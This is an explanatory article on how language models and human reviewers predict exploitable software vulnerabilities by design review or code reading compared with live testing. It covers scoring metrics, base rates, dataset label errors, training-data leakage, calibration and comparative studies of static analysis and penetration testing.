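# How well language models predict exploitable flaws without running an attack

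## What does it mean to predict a flaw without attacking?

Software engineers have long looked for security flaws by reading a system's design or source code and listing the places where an attacker could get in. Design reviews sometimes happen before anyone has written the code. Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, now review both designs and code. They predict that a system has a vulnerability, meaning a flaw that can break one of its security guarantees, before anyone has tried to exploit it.

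Desk analysis means judging security from documents or code alone. Live testing means running the system and trying to trigger or exploit the flaw, by hand or automatically. Their results often differ, partly because the two methods answer different questions.

### One invoice page, examined three ways

Suppose a company sells office supplies online. Customers log in to see their past invoices, and the address of each invoice page ends in the invoice number. A customer who changes 1041 to 1042 in the address gets the next invoice, which belongs to somebody else.

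Security engineers call this an insecure direct object reference. The program uses an identifier from the request to fetch a record and never checks whether the user may see it. The standard catalogue of software weaknesses lists the class as "Authorization Bypass Through User-Controlled Key", in MITRE's *CWE-639*. The mistake is simple but can do great damage. *Preventing Web Application Access Control Abuse*, a 2023 advisory by the US cybersecurity agency CISA with American and Australian partners, cites a 2019 breach that exposed more than 800 million personal financial files.

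In a design review, the reviewer might get a diagram with a browser, a web application and an invoice database, plus a sentence saying that customers can view their invoices. The usual exercise is threat modeling, which produces a structured list of what could go wrong, called a threat model. *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications* (Adamov, Fucci and colleagues, 2026) describes the work as starting from a diagram of how data flows and then applying a checklist. The best-known checklist is STRIDE, which Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg introduced at Microsoft. It stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. When the reviewer considers information disclosure at the arrow from database to browser, they ask what stops one customer from reading another's invoice.

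If the design gives no answer, the reviewer writes the threat down, and fixing it at this stage takes little work. But the diagram doesn't show whether the flaw exists in the code, because the programmer may have added a check that nobody drew or forgotten one that the design includes. *TRACE* (2026), which proposes its own threat modeling method, lists other weaknesses of STRIDE in its review of existing methods: the number of threats grows rapidly on larger diagrams, the result depends on the quality of the diagram, and the checklist doesn't rank threats by risk.

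Language models can do this step. Adamov and colleagues gave their model-based tool only the architecture, data-flow diagrams and descriptions of a deliberately vulnerable practice application. It listed an insecure direct object reference that Microsoft's own threat modeling tool missed. An expert gave credit if any listed threat described the vulnerability or the condition that enables it, so the result shows that the tool identified a relevant threat. The tool could not have determined from those inputs that the access check was missing.

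The reviewer then reads the source code and finds a function that takes the number from the address, fetches the row and returns the page without checking that the logged-in user owns the invoice. This is much better evidence. Static analysis tools also inspect source code, automatically and without running it. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* that these tools match patterns or trace data from untrusted inputs to sensitive operations, and that they rely heavily on handwritten rules. They are poorly suited to the invoice flaw because the fault is a missing line and the right check differs between applications. A language model may be able to infer from the word "invoice" that the record has an owner.

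The code reader can still be wrong, because the check may be in a gateway in front of the application, in shared code that runs before every request, or in the database's access rules. The company may also have switched the page off years ago.

In a live test, a tester with permission sets up two customer accounts on a copy of the system and tries to open one customer's invoice from the other's account. If the invoice opens, this confirms the flaw for that page in that environment. A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system to find its weaknesses, does this on a larger scale.

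A live test can confirm a prediction far better than it can refute one. If the invoice does not arrive, the untested page for delivery notes may still have the same fault. *Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), published by the US standards institute NIST, says that testing can give a more accurate picture than examining documents. But it warns that testers run short of time and avoid techniques that could disrupt the system, while attackers have neither constraint. It adds that testing is less likely than examination to reveal weaknesses in policy and configuration.

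In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an attack scenario without touching the system. For the invoice page, the staff might imagine that a customer phones to report seeing a stranger's invoice, then work out who would take the page down. This can expose a gap in the company's response, but it provides no evidence about the code. Of the three methods in the NIST scheme (testing, examination and interviewing), a tabletop exercise is closest to interviewing.

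### From bug to attacked flaw

In a report, "there is a flaw in the invoice page" could mean any of five things, each a stronger claim than the last.

| Claim | What it asserts | For the invoice page |
|---|---|---|
| Bug | The program does something its makers did not intend | The code never compares the invoice's owner with the person asking |
| Vulnerability | The fault can break a security guarantee | The company promises customers that nobody else sees their invoices |
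| Reachable flaw | An attacker's input can get to the faulty code | Any customer can call the page; it is not confined to an internal accounting tool |
| Exploitable flaw | A realistic attacker can reach the flaw and use it to gain something in the system as deployed | The stranger's invoice really comes back, and no gateway or database rule stops it |
| Flaw attacked in practice | Somebody has used it, or tried to, without permission | The company's logs show an outsider collecting invoices |

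A bug can take years to become a vulnerability. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's account of what its model found in real software, describes one such case in the video library FFmpeg. The mistake dates from 2003 but became a vulnerability only in 2010, when programmers restructured the code around it. A reviewer who flagged the line as dangerous in 2005 would have found a real bug that was not yet a vulnerability.

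Checking reachability rules out a lot of code. *OpenAnt* (Korda and Evron, 2026) describes a system that extracted 15,232 functions from the encryption library OpenSSL and kept only the 390 it could connect to an external entry point. A path through the code is still only weak evidence of reachability. *Code-Augur* (2026) requires an input that enters at the program's outer boundary and that the attacker could supply under the threat model. Calling an internal function directly does not count, since no attacker can do that.

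Published results are hardest to compare when they call a flaw "exploitable", because definitions of the word differ. Korda and Evron apply it at an early stage to vulnerable code that external input can reach, which is only the third claim in the table; their system considers the attacker's prospects later. In *Antiproof*, Shakevsky, Villa and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition, in which the flaw must give the attacker a new capability on a deployed system or a user's system, such as running code, reading files or getting past a login. CISA treats the term as a matter of degree, based on how easily an attacker can take advantage of the flaw.

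The last claim depends more on attackers than on software, so desk analysis can predict it but cannot confirm it. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* defines active exploitation as requiring reliable evidence that someone ran malicious code on a system without the owner's permission. Failed attempts count, but scanning, security research and published proofs of concept (inputs or programs that demonstrate a flaw when run) do not. CISA's *BOD 22-01* reports that attackers have used less than 4% of known vulnerabilities, based on historical data going back to 2019.

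### Proof of vulnerability and proof of exploitability

A test can run successfully without showing that an attacker could exploit the flaw. Shakevsky and colleagues distinguish two kinds of test. One, a proof of vulnerability, is an executable test that shows a violated security property in isolation. For the invoice page, a programmer could call the lookup function directly with another customer's number and get that customer's record. This confirms that the check is missing, but the test skips the login, the gateway and everything else between an outsider and the function. An expert still has to judge whether the flaw matters, because the test may have needed privileges that no attacker has, or a defence elsewhere may block the attack.

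A proof of exploitability runs end to end against a deployed system and must demonstrate a capability. The Antiproof system checks this with a planted secret. To test for unauthorised file reading, for instance, it places a random value in a protected file and accepts the proof only if it returns that value. A model cannot pass this check with a persuasive argument, and it has practically no chance of guessing the value. Proofs of exploitability were much rarer than proofs of vulnerability in the Antiproof scan of 50 projects, which yielded 510 of the former and 1,212 of the latter.

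Code-Augur and *P2Patch* (2026), a paper on automatic repair, require a "proof of vulnerability" to go through a real entry point, so the term refers to stronger evidence there than in Antiproof.

A model's written argument ranks below all of these. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares what different kinds of record establish about a single flaw. A written rationale explains why someone judged the code wrong, but doesn't establish that the judgment is correct. An input that triggers the flaw shows that the behaviour is reachable in the tested environment, though other paths to it may exist. Few such inputs are available for checking predictions. The paper cites a finding that 78.9% of publicly catalogued vulnerabilities have no public proof of concept, and it mentions one benchmark whose makers went through 448 catalogued vulnerabilities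 and kept 23 instances with working exploits.

### What the model may look at, and what it may run

Reports that "AI finds vulnerabilities" mix three settings.

In the design-only setting, the model sees diagrams and descriptions. The threat modeling experiment by Adamov and colleagues belongs here.

In the code-reading setting, the model gets a repository and tools for searching it. Li and colleagues observed two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, inspecting source files and running text searches for functions that might matter. They disabled internet search but left on the agents' built-in tools, and both agents can execute commands. The study therefore mostly measures code reading, but it can't guarantee that the agents only read the code.

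In the code-running setting, an agent can also build and run the program to check for suspected flaws. Carlini and colleagues used this setting, placing each target and its source code in an isolated container. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the program to confirm or reject it, and repeated these steps as needed. It then reported either no bug or a bug with a proof-of-concept exploit.

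Many of the best-known results of 2026 come from tests in which the model could run code. In April, Carlini and colleagues announced that Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser. The UK's AI Security Institute reported further progress by the same model in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which used hacking challenges and simulated multi-step attacks. These are strong results about what an agent can do with a running target, but they do not measure how well a model predicts flaws without running an attack.

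Anthropic sent the makers of Firefox 112 bugs found with an earlier model, Opus 4.6, and every one proved real. Carlini and colleagues credit a tool that detects memory errors while a program runs, which they say perfectly separates real bugs from hallucinations. The result therefore reflects both the model and the detector. To judge how well the model finds bugs by reading code alone, one would need to know how many suspected bugs it dropped before writing its reports, and the perfect score doesn't show whether that was a handful or thousands.

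Some systems predict flaws first and then test them. OpenAnt goes through five stages of analysis, including one in which a model reasons as a remote attacker would, and runs code only in the sixth. The flaws left after the fifth stage are predictions from analysis alone, and the sixth keeps only those that survive a test.

### False alarm and false reassurance

A prediction can be wrong in two ways. In a false alarm, the model reports a flaw in the invoice page although a database rule protects it. In a false reassurance, the model misses a real flaw and the page exposes customers' invoices. False alarms lower precision, the share of reported flaws that are real, and false reassurances lower recall, the share of real flaws that the model reports.

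A false alarm wastes somebody's time, and language models have made such reports easy to produce. *Ulysses* (2026) describes AI-generated reports that were fluent and plausible but included no proof that the flaw was real. In May 2026, GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source code, revised its reward programme for reported flaws to reduce low-effort and AI-generated submissions. False alarms also weaken security, because people who have read many bad warnings start to ignore the good ones.

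False reassurance is harder to notice than a false alarm. Someone can check a false alarm and dismiss it, but nobody has a reason to look for a missed flaw until an attacker finds it. Live testing reduces this error but can also cause it if people take a failed test as evidence that the code is safe. Shakevsky and colleagues state that a rejected proof means only that that proof failed. P2Patch allows three outcomes, "reproduced", "blocked" and "inconclusive", and a timeout or a failed build is not evidence that anything blocked the attack. *The History Is the Detector* (2026), which reports a scan of 14 software projects, also counts rejected findings separately from those still waiting for a test.

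Reducing false alarms tends to increase missed flaws, and vice versa. Code-Augur reports a candidate only if it can construct an input that reaches the flaw from outside. This gives maintainers fewer false alarms, but it also leaves out real flaws for which the tool fails to construct such an input.

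## How is such a prediction scored?

Researchers score a reviewer, human or machine, by giving it a set of items, such as functions, and recording which ones it flags as flawed. They use an oracle, which may be an expert's label, a crash or a completed exploit, to determine which items really are flawed. True positives (TP) are flawed items that the reviewer flagged, and false positives (FP) are harmless items that it flagged. False negatives (FN) are flawed items that it missed, and true negatives (TN) are harmless items that it did not flag.

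Suppose a codebase has 1,000 functions, 10 of which are flawed. A model flags 9 of the flawed functions and 5% of the 990 harmless ones (about 50).

| Measure | Formula | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | TP / (TP + FP) | 9 of 59, about 15% |
| Recall | TP / (TP + FN) | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | 50 of 990, about 5% |
| False discovery rate | FP / (FP + TP) | 50 of 59, about 85% |

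The false-positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to confuse because both measure false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless functions that the model flags, while the false discovery rate is the share of its reports that are wrong. A seller could truthfully advertise this model as having "5% false positives" even though 85% of its reports are wrong.

Researchers often cannot calculate a false-positive rate for a scan of a whole project, because they cannot count the places where the tool correctly raised no warning. For live projects, Li and colleagues report the false discovery rate, which is the share of warnings that are wrong and requires checking only the warnings.

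### How the base rate changes precision

The base rate is the share of examined items that are truly flawed, 1% in the example. Now give the same model 1,000 functions of which 300 are flawed. It finds 270 of them and raises 35 false alarms on the other 700, so its precision is about 89%. Its recall and false-positive rate haven't changed. For recall r, false-positive rate f and base rate b:

precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

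At a base rate of 1%, the model would have to cut its false-positive rate from 5% to about 0.9% for half of its reports to be correct.

Public test sets differ by even more than this. Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023), in *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, examined four collections of functions that researchers use to train and test flaw detectors. Functions labelled as flawed made up 1.4% of one collection, D2A, and 46% of another, Devign. The model in the example would have a precision of 21% on D2A and 94% on Devign, so precision figures from different test sets can't be compared directly. Recall and false-positive rate are easier to compare, though they also change if one set has harder code.

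Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is even less useful when flaws are rare. In *VulValidate*, Zhang and Chen (2026) assembled a benchmark in which 97% of the functions are labeled "not vulnerable", so a program that always gives that answer scores 97%. The best of the five detectors they tried scored 96% but found only 40% of the flawed functions.

Many papers report the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. It also depends on the base rate, so in the example it rises from 26% to 89% with no change in the model. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) argue that a tool with a high F1 score can still be useless, because almost all real code is harmless and the tool may raise many false alarms on it. They propose tuning a detector until its false-positive rate falls below a fixed limit, such as 0.5%, and reporting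 the share of flaws it misses. On the 1,000 functions with 10 flaws, a 0.5% limit allows about five false alarms.

### What decides that a flaw is real

Experts can judge almost anything, even a design that nobody has built, but they often disagree. Two teams, Croft and colleagues and Risse and colleagues, separately labelled the same 70 functions. According to Zhang and Chen, the teams agreed on 77% of them, compared with 49% expected by chance. That gives a Cohen's kappa of 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Part of the difficulty is missing context. Risse and colleagues called 104 functions vulnerable across two datasets, and judged that none of them could be classified from the function's own text alone. Definitions also differ. Croft and colleagues found it hard to say whether a function that calls vulnerable code is itself vulnerable, and provisionally accepted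 labels that counted such functions as vulnerable.

Scoring against a list of known vulnerabilities avoids some of these arguments. Researchers run a tool on an old version of the code and check whether it reports a flaw that was later fixed. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth*, built such a list at Airbnb from outside researchers' reports, penetration tests and the company's own findings. Each flaw had to be present just before its fix and absent just after. The best model found 57% of 40 flaws (95% interval 42% to 72%) when it saw the code change that introduced them, and the best model in a search of the whole repository found 69% of 49 (56% to 81%). The intervals are wide because there were so few cases.

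These figures measure recall on flaws that were already known. Airbnb's records contained a disproportionate number of authorisation flaws, which Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri attribute to how their three sources find flaws. Nobody knows how the models would do on flaws that all three sources missed. Studies of threat models have the same limitation when they measure coverage, the share of a system's known flaws that the listed threats describe.

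Scoring against a list of known flaws can also count a real discovery as a false alarm. On their benchmark of 265 known flaws, Li and colleagues counted a warning as false if it involved a file with a known flaw but did not match that flaw. They accept that some of these warnings could be genuine. Under this rule, the coding agent Codex had a precision of about 40% on C and C++ code. On live projects in the same languages, where each warning was judged individually, its precision was 91%, though on only 22 warnings. The code and the scoring method both differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap came from each.

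Scoring also requires deciding whether a report matches a listed flaw, and researchers increasingly use another language model for this. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) compared such a model with two human annotators on 50 findings. The model agreed with the annotators on 48. In the other two cases it rejected a true match, an error that makes the tool being scored look worse than it is.

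Crashes are harder to dispute, but only some kinds of flaw cause them. The invoice page from the previous section shows a stranger's invoice without any error. A crash can also come from the test itself. In one case that Zhang and Chen describe, the faulty write that set off a memory-error detector came from the test program, and no code from the library under test had run.

A completed exploit is the best evidence that a flaw is real. In *MOSAIC-Bench*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) re-ran by hand a sample of 100 cases that their automatic exploit test had marked vulnerable, and confirmed all 100. The error rate among such cases could still be as high as about 3%, and the audit did not sample the cases marked secure.

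Maintainers know things about their software that outsiders miss. When Li and colleagues ran the scanner CodeQL on the multimedia project gpac, 4,827 of its 6,345 warnings came from a single convention. The code doesn't check whether certain functions return an empty value, because they never do when programmers use them as intended. A maintainer could dismiss these warnings at once. But maintainers may also reject a real flaw because it falls outside their threat model, or fix a harmless bug as a precaution, so an accepted fix is weak evidence that an attacker could have exploited the bug.

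### Why a failed exploit does not prove safety

An exploit may fail because the test was poor, even if the code is unsafe, so a tool's score depends on how researchers count failures. Korda and Evron submitted 190 predicted flaws to automatic tests, which confirmed 144. Of the other 46, the tests recorded one as blocked, failed to reproduce 13, gave no clear result for 24 and ended in an error for 8. Precision is 76% if all 46 count as wrong predictions, and 91% if the unclear results and errors are left out.

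Zhang and Chen ask for much more before they overturn a "vulnerable" label. They require, among other things, proof that the suspect line ran, an input aimed at the suspected flaw, a tool that can detect it and a record of how widely they searched. They also want an explanation, based on the source code, of why the attack could not work. In one of their examples, a dataset had stored only 23 lines of a 129-line function, and the fragment ran without any problem because the flaw was in the missing part.

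### What happens when researchers check only the reports

Many studies check each of a tool's warnings but not the code it didn't flag. This measures precision but not recall, because any flaws the tool missed are in the unchecked code. In the example of 1,000 functions, a model that reported only two flaws, both real, would get a perfect score from such a study even though it missed the other eight.

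Checking some of the unflagged functions would help, but it takes a lot of work when flaws are rare. The model in the first example left 941 functions unflagged, and one of them was flawed. A random sample of 100 would miss that function about nine times out of ten.

Li and colleagues had this problem on 24 live projects and modules. They obtained verdicts on 6,442 warnings and could estimate false discovery rates, but they make no claim about recall there and instead measured it on the separate benchmark of known flaws. Korda and Evron chose not to measure recall, arguing that public lists include many kinds of flaw that their system does not look for, such as missing resource limits. That is a fair reason not to use those lists, but we still don't know how many real flaws their filters discarded in narrowing 64,132 functions to 190 findings.

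Codex produced the verdicts in Li and colleagues' study and was also one of the tools under test, with the lowest false discovery rate. The researchers checked 621 of its verdicts by hand and found 94% correct, or an estimated 98% after weighting the sample to match all the warnings. For each tool and repository, they sampled up to five warnings with each verdict. This should cover most of the few warnings that Codex itself raised, so a serious bias towards its own warnings is unlikely.

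### Wrong labels and duplicates

The makers of most large public datasets label functions by finding a commit (a recorded change to the code) that fixed a known vulnerability and marking every function it changed as vulnerable. But commits often include other changes too. Zhang and Chen describe a fix in the compression library zstd that changed four functions. Only one had the flaw, and the other three had just gained debugging messages. BigVul, one of the most widely used datasets, labels all four as vulnerable.

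Korda and Evron distrust such datasets because, they report, 20–71% of the labels were inaccurate and 17–99% of the samples were duplicates. These figures come from a 2023 study by Croft and colleagues, not from the work on PrimeVul, the dataset that Ding and colleagues published in 2024 and that Korda and Evron go on to discuss. Two members of Croft's team read 70 samples from each of four datasets and judged 20% of the "vulnerable" labels wrong in Devign, 46% in BigVul and 71% in D2A. They found no errors in Juliet, whose makers wrote the flaws on purpose. The duplication rates the team measured run from 10% in Devign to 98% in D2A, so the quoted range is slightly off at both ends.

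Later audits confirm that the problem is serious, but their estimates of its size differ. The table shows the share of "vulnerable" labels that each audit upheld.

| Dataset | Croft and colleagues | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Zhang and Chen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 54% | 25% | 39% | 40% |
| Devign | 80% | 24% | 47% | not examined |
| DiverseVul | not examined | 60% | 65% | 56% |
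| PrimeVul | not examined | 86–92% | not examined | 92% |

Ding and colleagues took their BigVul and DiverseVul figures from an earlier audit. The large gap for Devign is probably because the two teams judged labels by different criteria. Croft and colleagues accepted a label if the changed code was relevant to the reported vulnerability, while Ding and colleagues required the function itself to contain the flaw.

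Zhang and Chen's audit from October 2026 is by far the largest. An AI agent rebuilt old versions of the software and ran the code to try to trigger the flaw in each of 35,849 functions labelled vulnerable. It confirmed 57% of the labels, corrected 19% and could not decide on 22%; the remaining 1.5% yielded no usable test. Two authors then reviewed 581 of the decisions without knowing the agent's conclusions, and agreed with at least 90% in every group. A confirmed function has a real defect, but an attacker may be unable to reach it. The audit left most "not vulnerable" labels unchecked, although some of those functions may have undiscovered flaws.

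Bad labels can make a detector look much better than it is. Zhang and Chen rescored the existing predictions of LineVul, a detector trained on BigVul, after correcting the labels and removing undecided cases. Its precision fell from 91% to 47%.

Functions that appear in both the training data and the test can inflate a model's score. When Croft and colleagues removed these duplicates, LineVul's recall fell from 63% to 5% on D2A but hardly changed on BigVul. In *R+R*, Yadav and Wilson (2025) retrained models from several published papers on data without duplicates and concluded that the original studies had overestimated performance. They also found that more high-quality training data could improve the models.

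### Leaked answers

Ding and colleagues found that up to 18.9% of one dataset's test samples were exact copies of training functions. They also note that a random split can leak information, because a model may train on later code and be tested on earlier code. PrimeVul removes the copies and splits the data by date. StarCoder2, a language model, had an F1 score of 68% on BigVul and 3% on PrimeVul. Flawed functions are also rarer in PrimeVul, about 3% against 6%, so cleaner data explains only part of the drop. The result is now mainly of historical interest as a measure of models, but it still shows how much a test set can inflate a model's score.

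Large language models pose an additional problem because their training data includes much of the public internet, where vulnerability reports are published. A model that appears to discover a flaw may be recalling it from a report. Korda and Evron cite an analysis of programming benchmarks in which pass rates were up to 4.9 times as high on leaked samples as on others. They also note that Juliet's file names reveal the type of flaw, so a model can get the category right without reading the code.

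Newer code reduces this risk. For 21 of their 24 live projects and modules, Li and colleagues used versions dated after the reported training cutoffs of the two newest models. This is only limited help, since most of the code in a recent version of Linux is years old. Airbnb's private flaws are less likely to be in any training data, but outsiders can't repeat the test.

### Do the probabilities mean anything?

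A model may give a probability instead of a yes or no. It is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. For example, of 100 suspected flaws that it rates at 70%, about 70 should be real. The usual measure is expected calibration error. Researchers group predictions by stated confidence and find the gap in each group between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. The error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size. A perfectly calibrated model has an error of 0, while a model that always gives 90% confidence and is right 20% of the time has an error of 0.7.

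A well-calibrated prediction is not necessarily useful. *CALIBER* (2026) warns that a model can look well calibrated by giving the average rate every time. In the first example, a model that rated every function as 1% likely to be flawed would be perfectly calibrated, but its ratings would not help the developer tell which functions were flawed. The Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), also rewards a model for telling the cases apart.

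*An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) measured calibration for a related task. The study had three models write 36,000 short programs and state how likely each was to be secure, then ran functional and exploit tests. All three models were overconfident, with average calibration errors of 0.25 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 0.41 for Qwen3-Coder-Next and 0.46 for GPT-4o-mini. When the models had to repair flaws in real repositories, the errors rose to between 0.70 and 0.73.

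The scoring probably exaggerates the models' overconfidence. Siddiq and colleagues asked the models to assume that the code worked, but counted a program as secure only if it also passed its functional tests, so a safe but broken program counted against the model. Calibration on the short programs improved when the researchers left out programs that didn't work, which fits this explanation. The models are also small or old by the standards of late 2026. They were judging their own code, and may be better or worse at judging code they didn't write.

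*ObliVul* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for a specialised detector that scores existing functions. The detector's raw scores generally matched the share of functions that were vulnerable, and a standard statistical correction changed them only slightly. Its error rate also generally rose as less confident predictions were included, so a reviewer could sensibly start with the most confident ones.

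A detector's calibration depends on the base rate of flaws. Suppose a detector is calibrated on a test set where 30% of functions are flawed, and it gives a function a 70% chance of being flawed. If a developer uses it on a codebase where only 1% of functions are flawed, and nothing else changes, a function with that same score has about a 5% chance of being flawed.

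## What did paper reviews and hands-on tests find when people did both?

Studies of human reviewers give a baseline for a language model's predictions. A few research teams have examined the same software by desk analysis and by live testing, then compared the flaws each method found. The desk analysis is mostly static analysis, in which a tool flags possible flaws and a person checks each warning. Two of the main studies come from North Carolina State University, where researchers compared four techniques on health-record software in 2011 and repeated the comparison on a much larger system about ten years later.

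### Four techniques on two health-record systems

In his 2011 master's thesis, *Improving the Security of Electronic Health Record Systems*, Austin examined Tolven eCHR (about 467,000 lines of code) and OpenEMR (about 278,000), two open-source programs that stored real patients' records in the United States. Austin and his supervisor, Laurie Williams, published the same comparison that year as *One Technique Is Not Enough*.

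For static analysis, the team ran the commercial tool Fortify 360 and sorted its warnings by reading the code, sometimes recreating an attack when they were still unsure. For automated penetration testing, they used AppScan, which crawls a running website and tries various attacks. In exploratory manual testing, people attacked the site from experience, without a written plan. Systematic manual testing followed a plan of 137 tests that Smith and Williams had derived from the software's functional requirements, and Austin reused their results.

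| Technique | Tolven: real flaws | Tolven: wrong reports | Tolven: hours | OpenEMR: real flaws | OpenEMR: wrong reports | OpenEMR: hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 50 | 2,265 of 2,315 (98%) | 18 | 1,321 | 3,715 of 5,036 (74%) | 40 |
| Automated penetration testing | 22 | 15 of 37 (41%) | 1 | 710 | 25 of 735 (3%) | 10 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 0 | none | 15 | 12 | none | 30 |
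| Systematic manual testing | 37 | none | 67 | 63 | none | 67 |

The hours cover only people's time, not the six to eight hours of unattended scanning per system. The 67 hours for systematic testing include 60 that Smith and Williams spent developing their method and writing the plan. They did this work only once, but the thesis includes the 60 hours in both systems' totals. A team that already had a plan would need only about seven hours per system and would find nine flaws an hour in OpenEMR instead of one.

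Many of the false alarms did not account for how the program worked. Fortify flagged every pseudo-random number in Tolven, although the program's security did not depend on any of them. It also flagged comments that contained the word "password" and error messages that no user would ever see.

The largest count in the table also includes many flaws with the same cause. Of the 1,321 real flaws that static analysis found in OpenEMR, 984 were SQL injection flaws, which let an attacker's input alter a database command. OpenEMR sends all its database queries through one in-house function that doesn't check input properly, and the tool reported the calls to it separately. Fixing that function might have removed most of the 984.

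The techniques found almost entirely different flaws. Across both systems, static analysis found 1,371 flaws, including 5 of the 12 from exploratory testing, 6 of the 100 from systematic testing and 5 of the 732 from automated penetration testing. Static analysis alone therefore found at least 1,355.

Some of this gap may exist because the reports are hard to match. A static tool reports the line of code where the damage would occur, while a penetration testing tool reports the web address and the input that got through. Someone has to trace the path between them to see that both describe the same flaw. Austin reports no overlap between the 989 SQL injection flaws from static analysis and the 214 from AppScan, and notes that they were often in different files. That doesn't rule out overlap, because an entry point and the line it endangers are often in different files.

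Systematic testing found 66 cases where the software failed to keep a proper audit record, and static analysis found none of them. Static analysis also missed flaws such as session hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a logged-in user's session. Austin expects other static tools to miss these too, because they arise from the way the application interacts with the browser and the server's configuration. AppScan, by contrast, worked through the user interface and did not report that both programs failed to clean data before displaying it, which is a weakness in the code's design.

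All four techniques together still missed flaws. Two students who examined Tolven for a university class found several more, including a weakness in five input fields that let an attacker inject a script. If researchers had used the combined results as their list of known flaws, they would have overestimated every technique's recall.

A 2013 follow-up, *A comparison of the efficiency and effectiveness of vulnerability discovery techniques*, added a third system, PatientOS, and again found the tools' results "largely orthogonal". On PatientOS, 92% of the static analysis warnings were wrong.

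### The same comparison on four million lines

*Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?* (Elder, Zahan and colleagues, 2022) repeated the study on OpenMRS, a medical-records system with about four million lines of code. Five researchers ran two static tools and two automated penetration testing tools and reviewed the results. For exploratory testing, 62 graduate students each spent three hours attacking the system. Students and researchers also wrote 131 systematic tests, based mainly on a public checklist from the web security organisation OWASP.

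The team counted two reports as separate flaws only if developers could fix them independently, or if this was unclear. This rule reduced the 787 correct alerts from the automated penetration tests to 23 flaws.

| Technique | Flaws found | More severe | Found by no other technique | Flaws per student hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static analysis | 823 | 142 | 822 | 1.17 |
| Exploratory manual testing | 185 | 165 | 157 | 2.22 |
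| Systematic manual testing | 37 | 32 | 11 | 0.69 |
| Automated penetration testing | 23 | 17 | 13 | 0.55 |

The study found 1,033 flaws, and only about 30 of them were found by more than one technique. The three techniques that attack the running application together found 211. Static analysis found only one of those 211, a server setting that let error pages reveal details of the system.

Part of this again comes from how the tools count flaws. The static tools reported 233 functions that accepted web requests too freely, which can help an attacker trick a logged-in user's browser into sending a request. One automated penetration testing tool reported the application's lack of protection against such tricks as a single flaw. The techniques also looked for different things. More than half of the flaws that the static tools reported fell outside OWASP's list of the ten most critical web risks,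 and some were database connections that the program might leave open.

Static analysis found by far the most flaws, but Elder and colleagues rated only 17% of them as more severe, compared with 89% of those from exploratory testing. The students found 119 of the 150 more severe injection flaws. One static tool, Sonarqube, found no injection flaws of any severity. The severity ratings are partly desk judgements, since they started from the tools' labels and the researchers adjusted some after reviewing the results and talking to the OpenMRS team.

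Only 20 of the static tools' 962 warnings were wrong, a false discovery rate of 2%, compared with 74% and 98% in the two systems of 2011. Elder and colleagues point to similar results in recent NIST tool evaluations and think static tools for Java may have improved. They also used a lenient standard, counting a warning as correct if the problem could lead to a breach, even if nobody had found a way to exploit it. For example, they accepted a warning that the program stored malicious input unchanged, without having to show that anything would later run it. The 2% rate is therefore weak evidence of how many of the flaws were exploitable.

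Running the software didn't guarantee accurate reports either. Of the alerts from OWASP's automated tool, ZAP, 5% were false, compared with 91% from the commercial tool. Most of the commercial tool's false alerts came from one rule about file paths. Without that rule, about 31% of its alerts would have been false.

### How much time does each technique take?

The two studies got different results for the speed of automated penetration testing. In the 2011 study, it was the fastest technique, finding 22 flaws an hour on Tolven and 71 on OpenEMR. In the later study, it was the slowest for students, and even the researchers found at most 1.8 flaws an hour with it. Elder and colleagues suspect that the earlier study counted alerts as flaws. Their own data had 34 correct alerts for each flaw, which alone could account for most of the difference.

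Exploratory testing was the students' fastest technique, but this ranking may not hold for experts. The researchers estimated that they confirmed 18 to 32 flaws an hour when reviewing static warnings, at least 15 times the students' rate. They did no exploratory testing themselves, so the study doesn't show which technique is faster for experts. The students' rates also rely on self-reported times and include flaws that other students found too. After the researchers removed duplicates and errors, 186 hours of exploratory testing had produced 185 flaws, or about one an hour.

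In *Static analysis versus penetration testing* (2013), a controlled experiment by Scandariato, Walden and Joosen, nine participants examined two open-source blogging applications. They found more flaws in less time with static analysis than with penetration testing, but the experiment was small, so this result is only suggestive. According to Elder and colleagues, the participants enjoyed the penetration testing tools more but thought static analysis was a better starting point for a new security team.

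### One person reading the code

A security expert reading source code is a closer match for a language model than a static tool is, because both the expert and the model can work out what code is meant to do. In *Exploring the Relationship Between Web Application Development Tools and Security*, Finifter and Wagner studied nine versions of a small web application, each written by a different professional team for a programming contest. Finifter read the code of every version, and the pair then ran an automated penetration testing tool, Burp Suite, on each. Reading was more effective, but they judged the two methods complementary.

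Finifter went beyond reading and confirmed each suspected flaw by developing an exploit. This removed false alarms from the results, so they don't show how often a suspicion from reading alone was wrong. The study also had only one reader, and another might have noticed different flaws.

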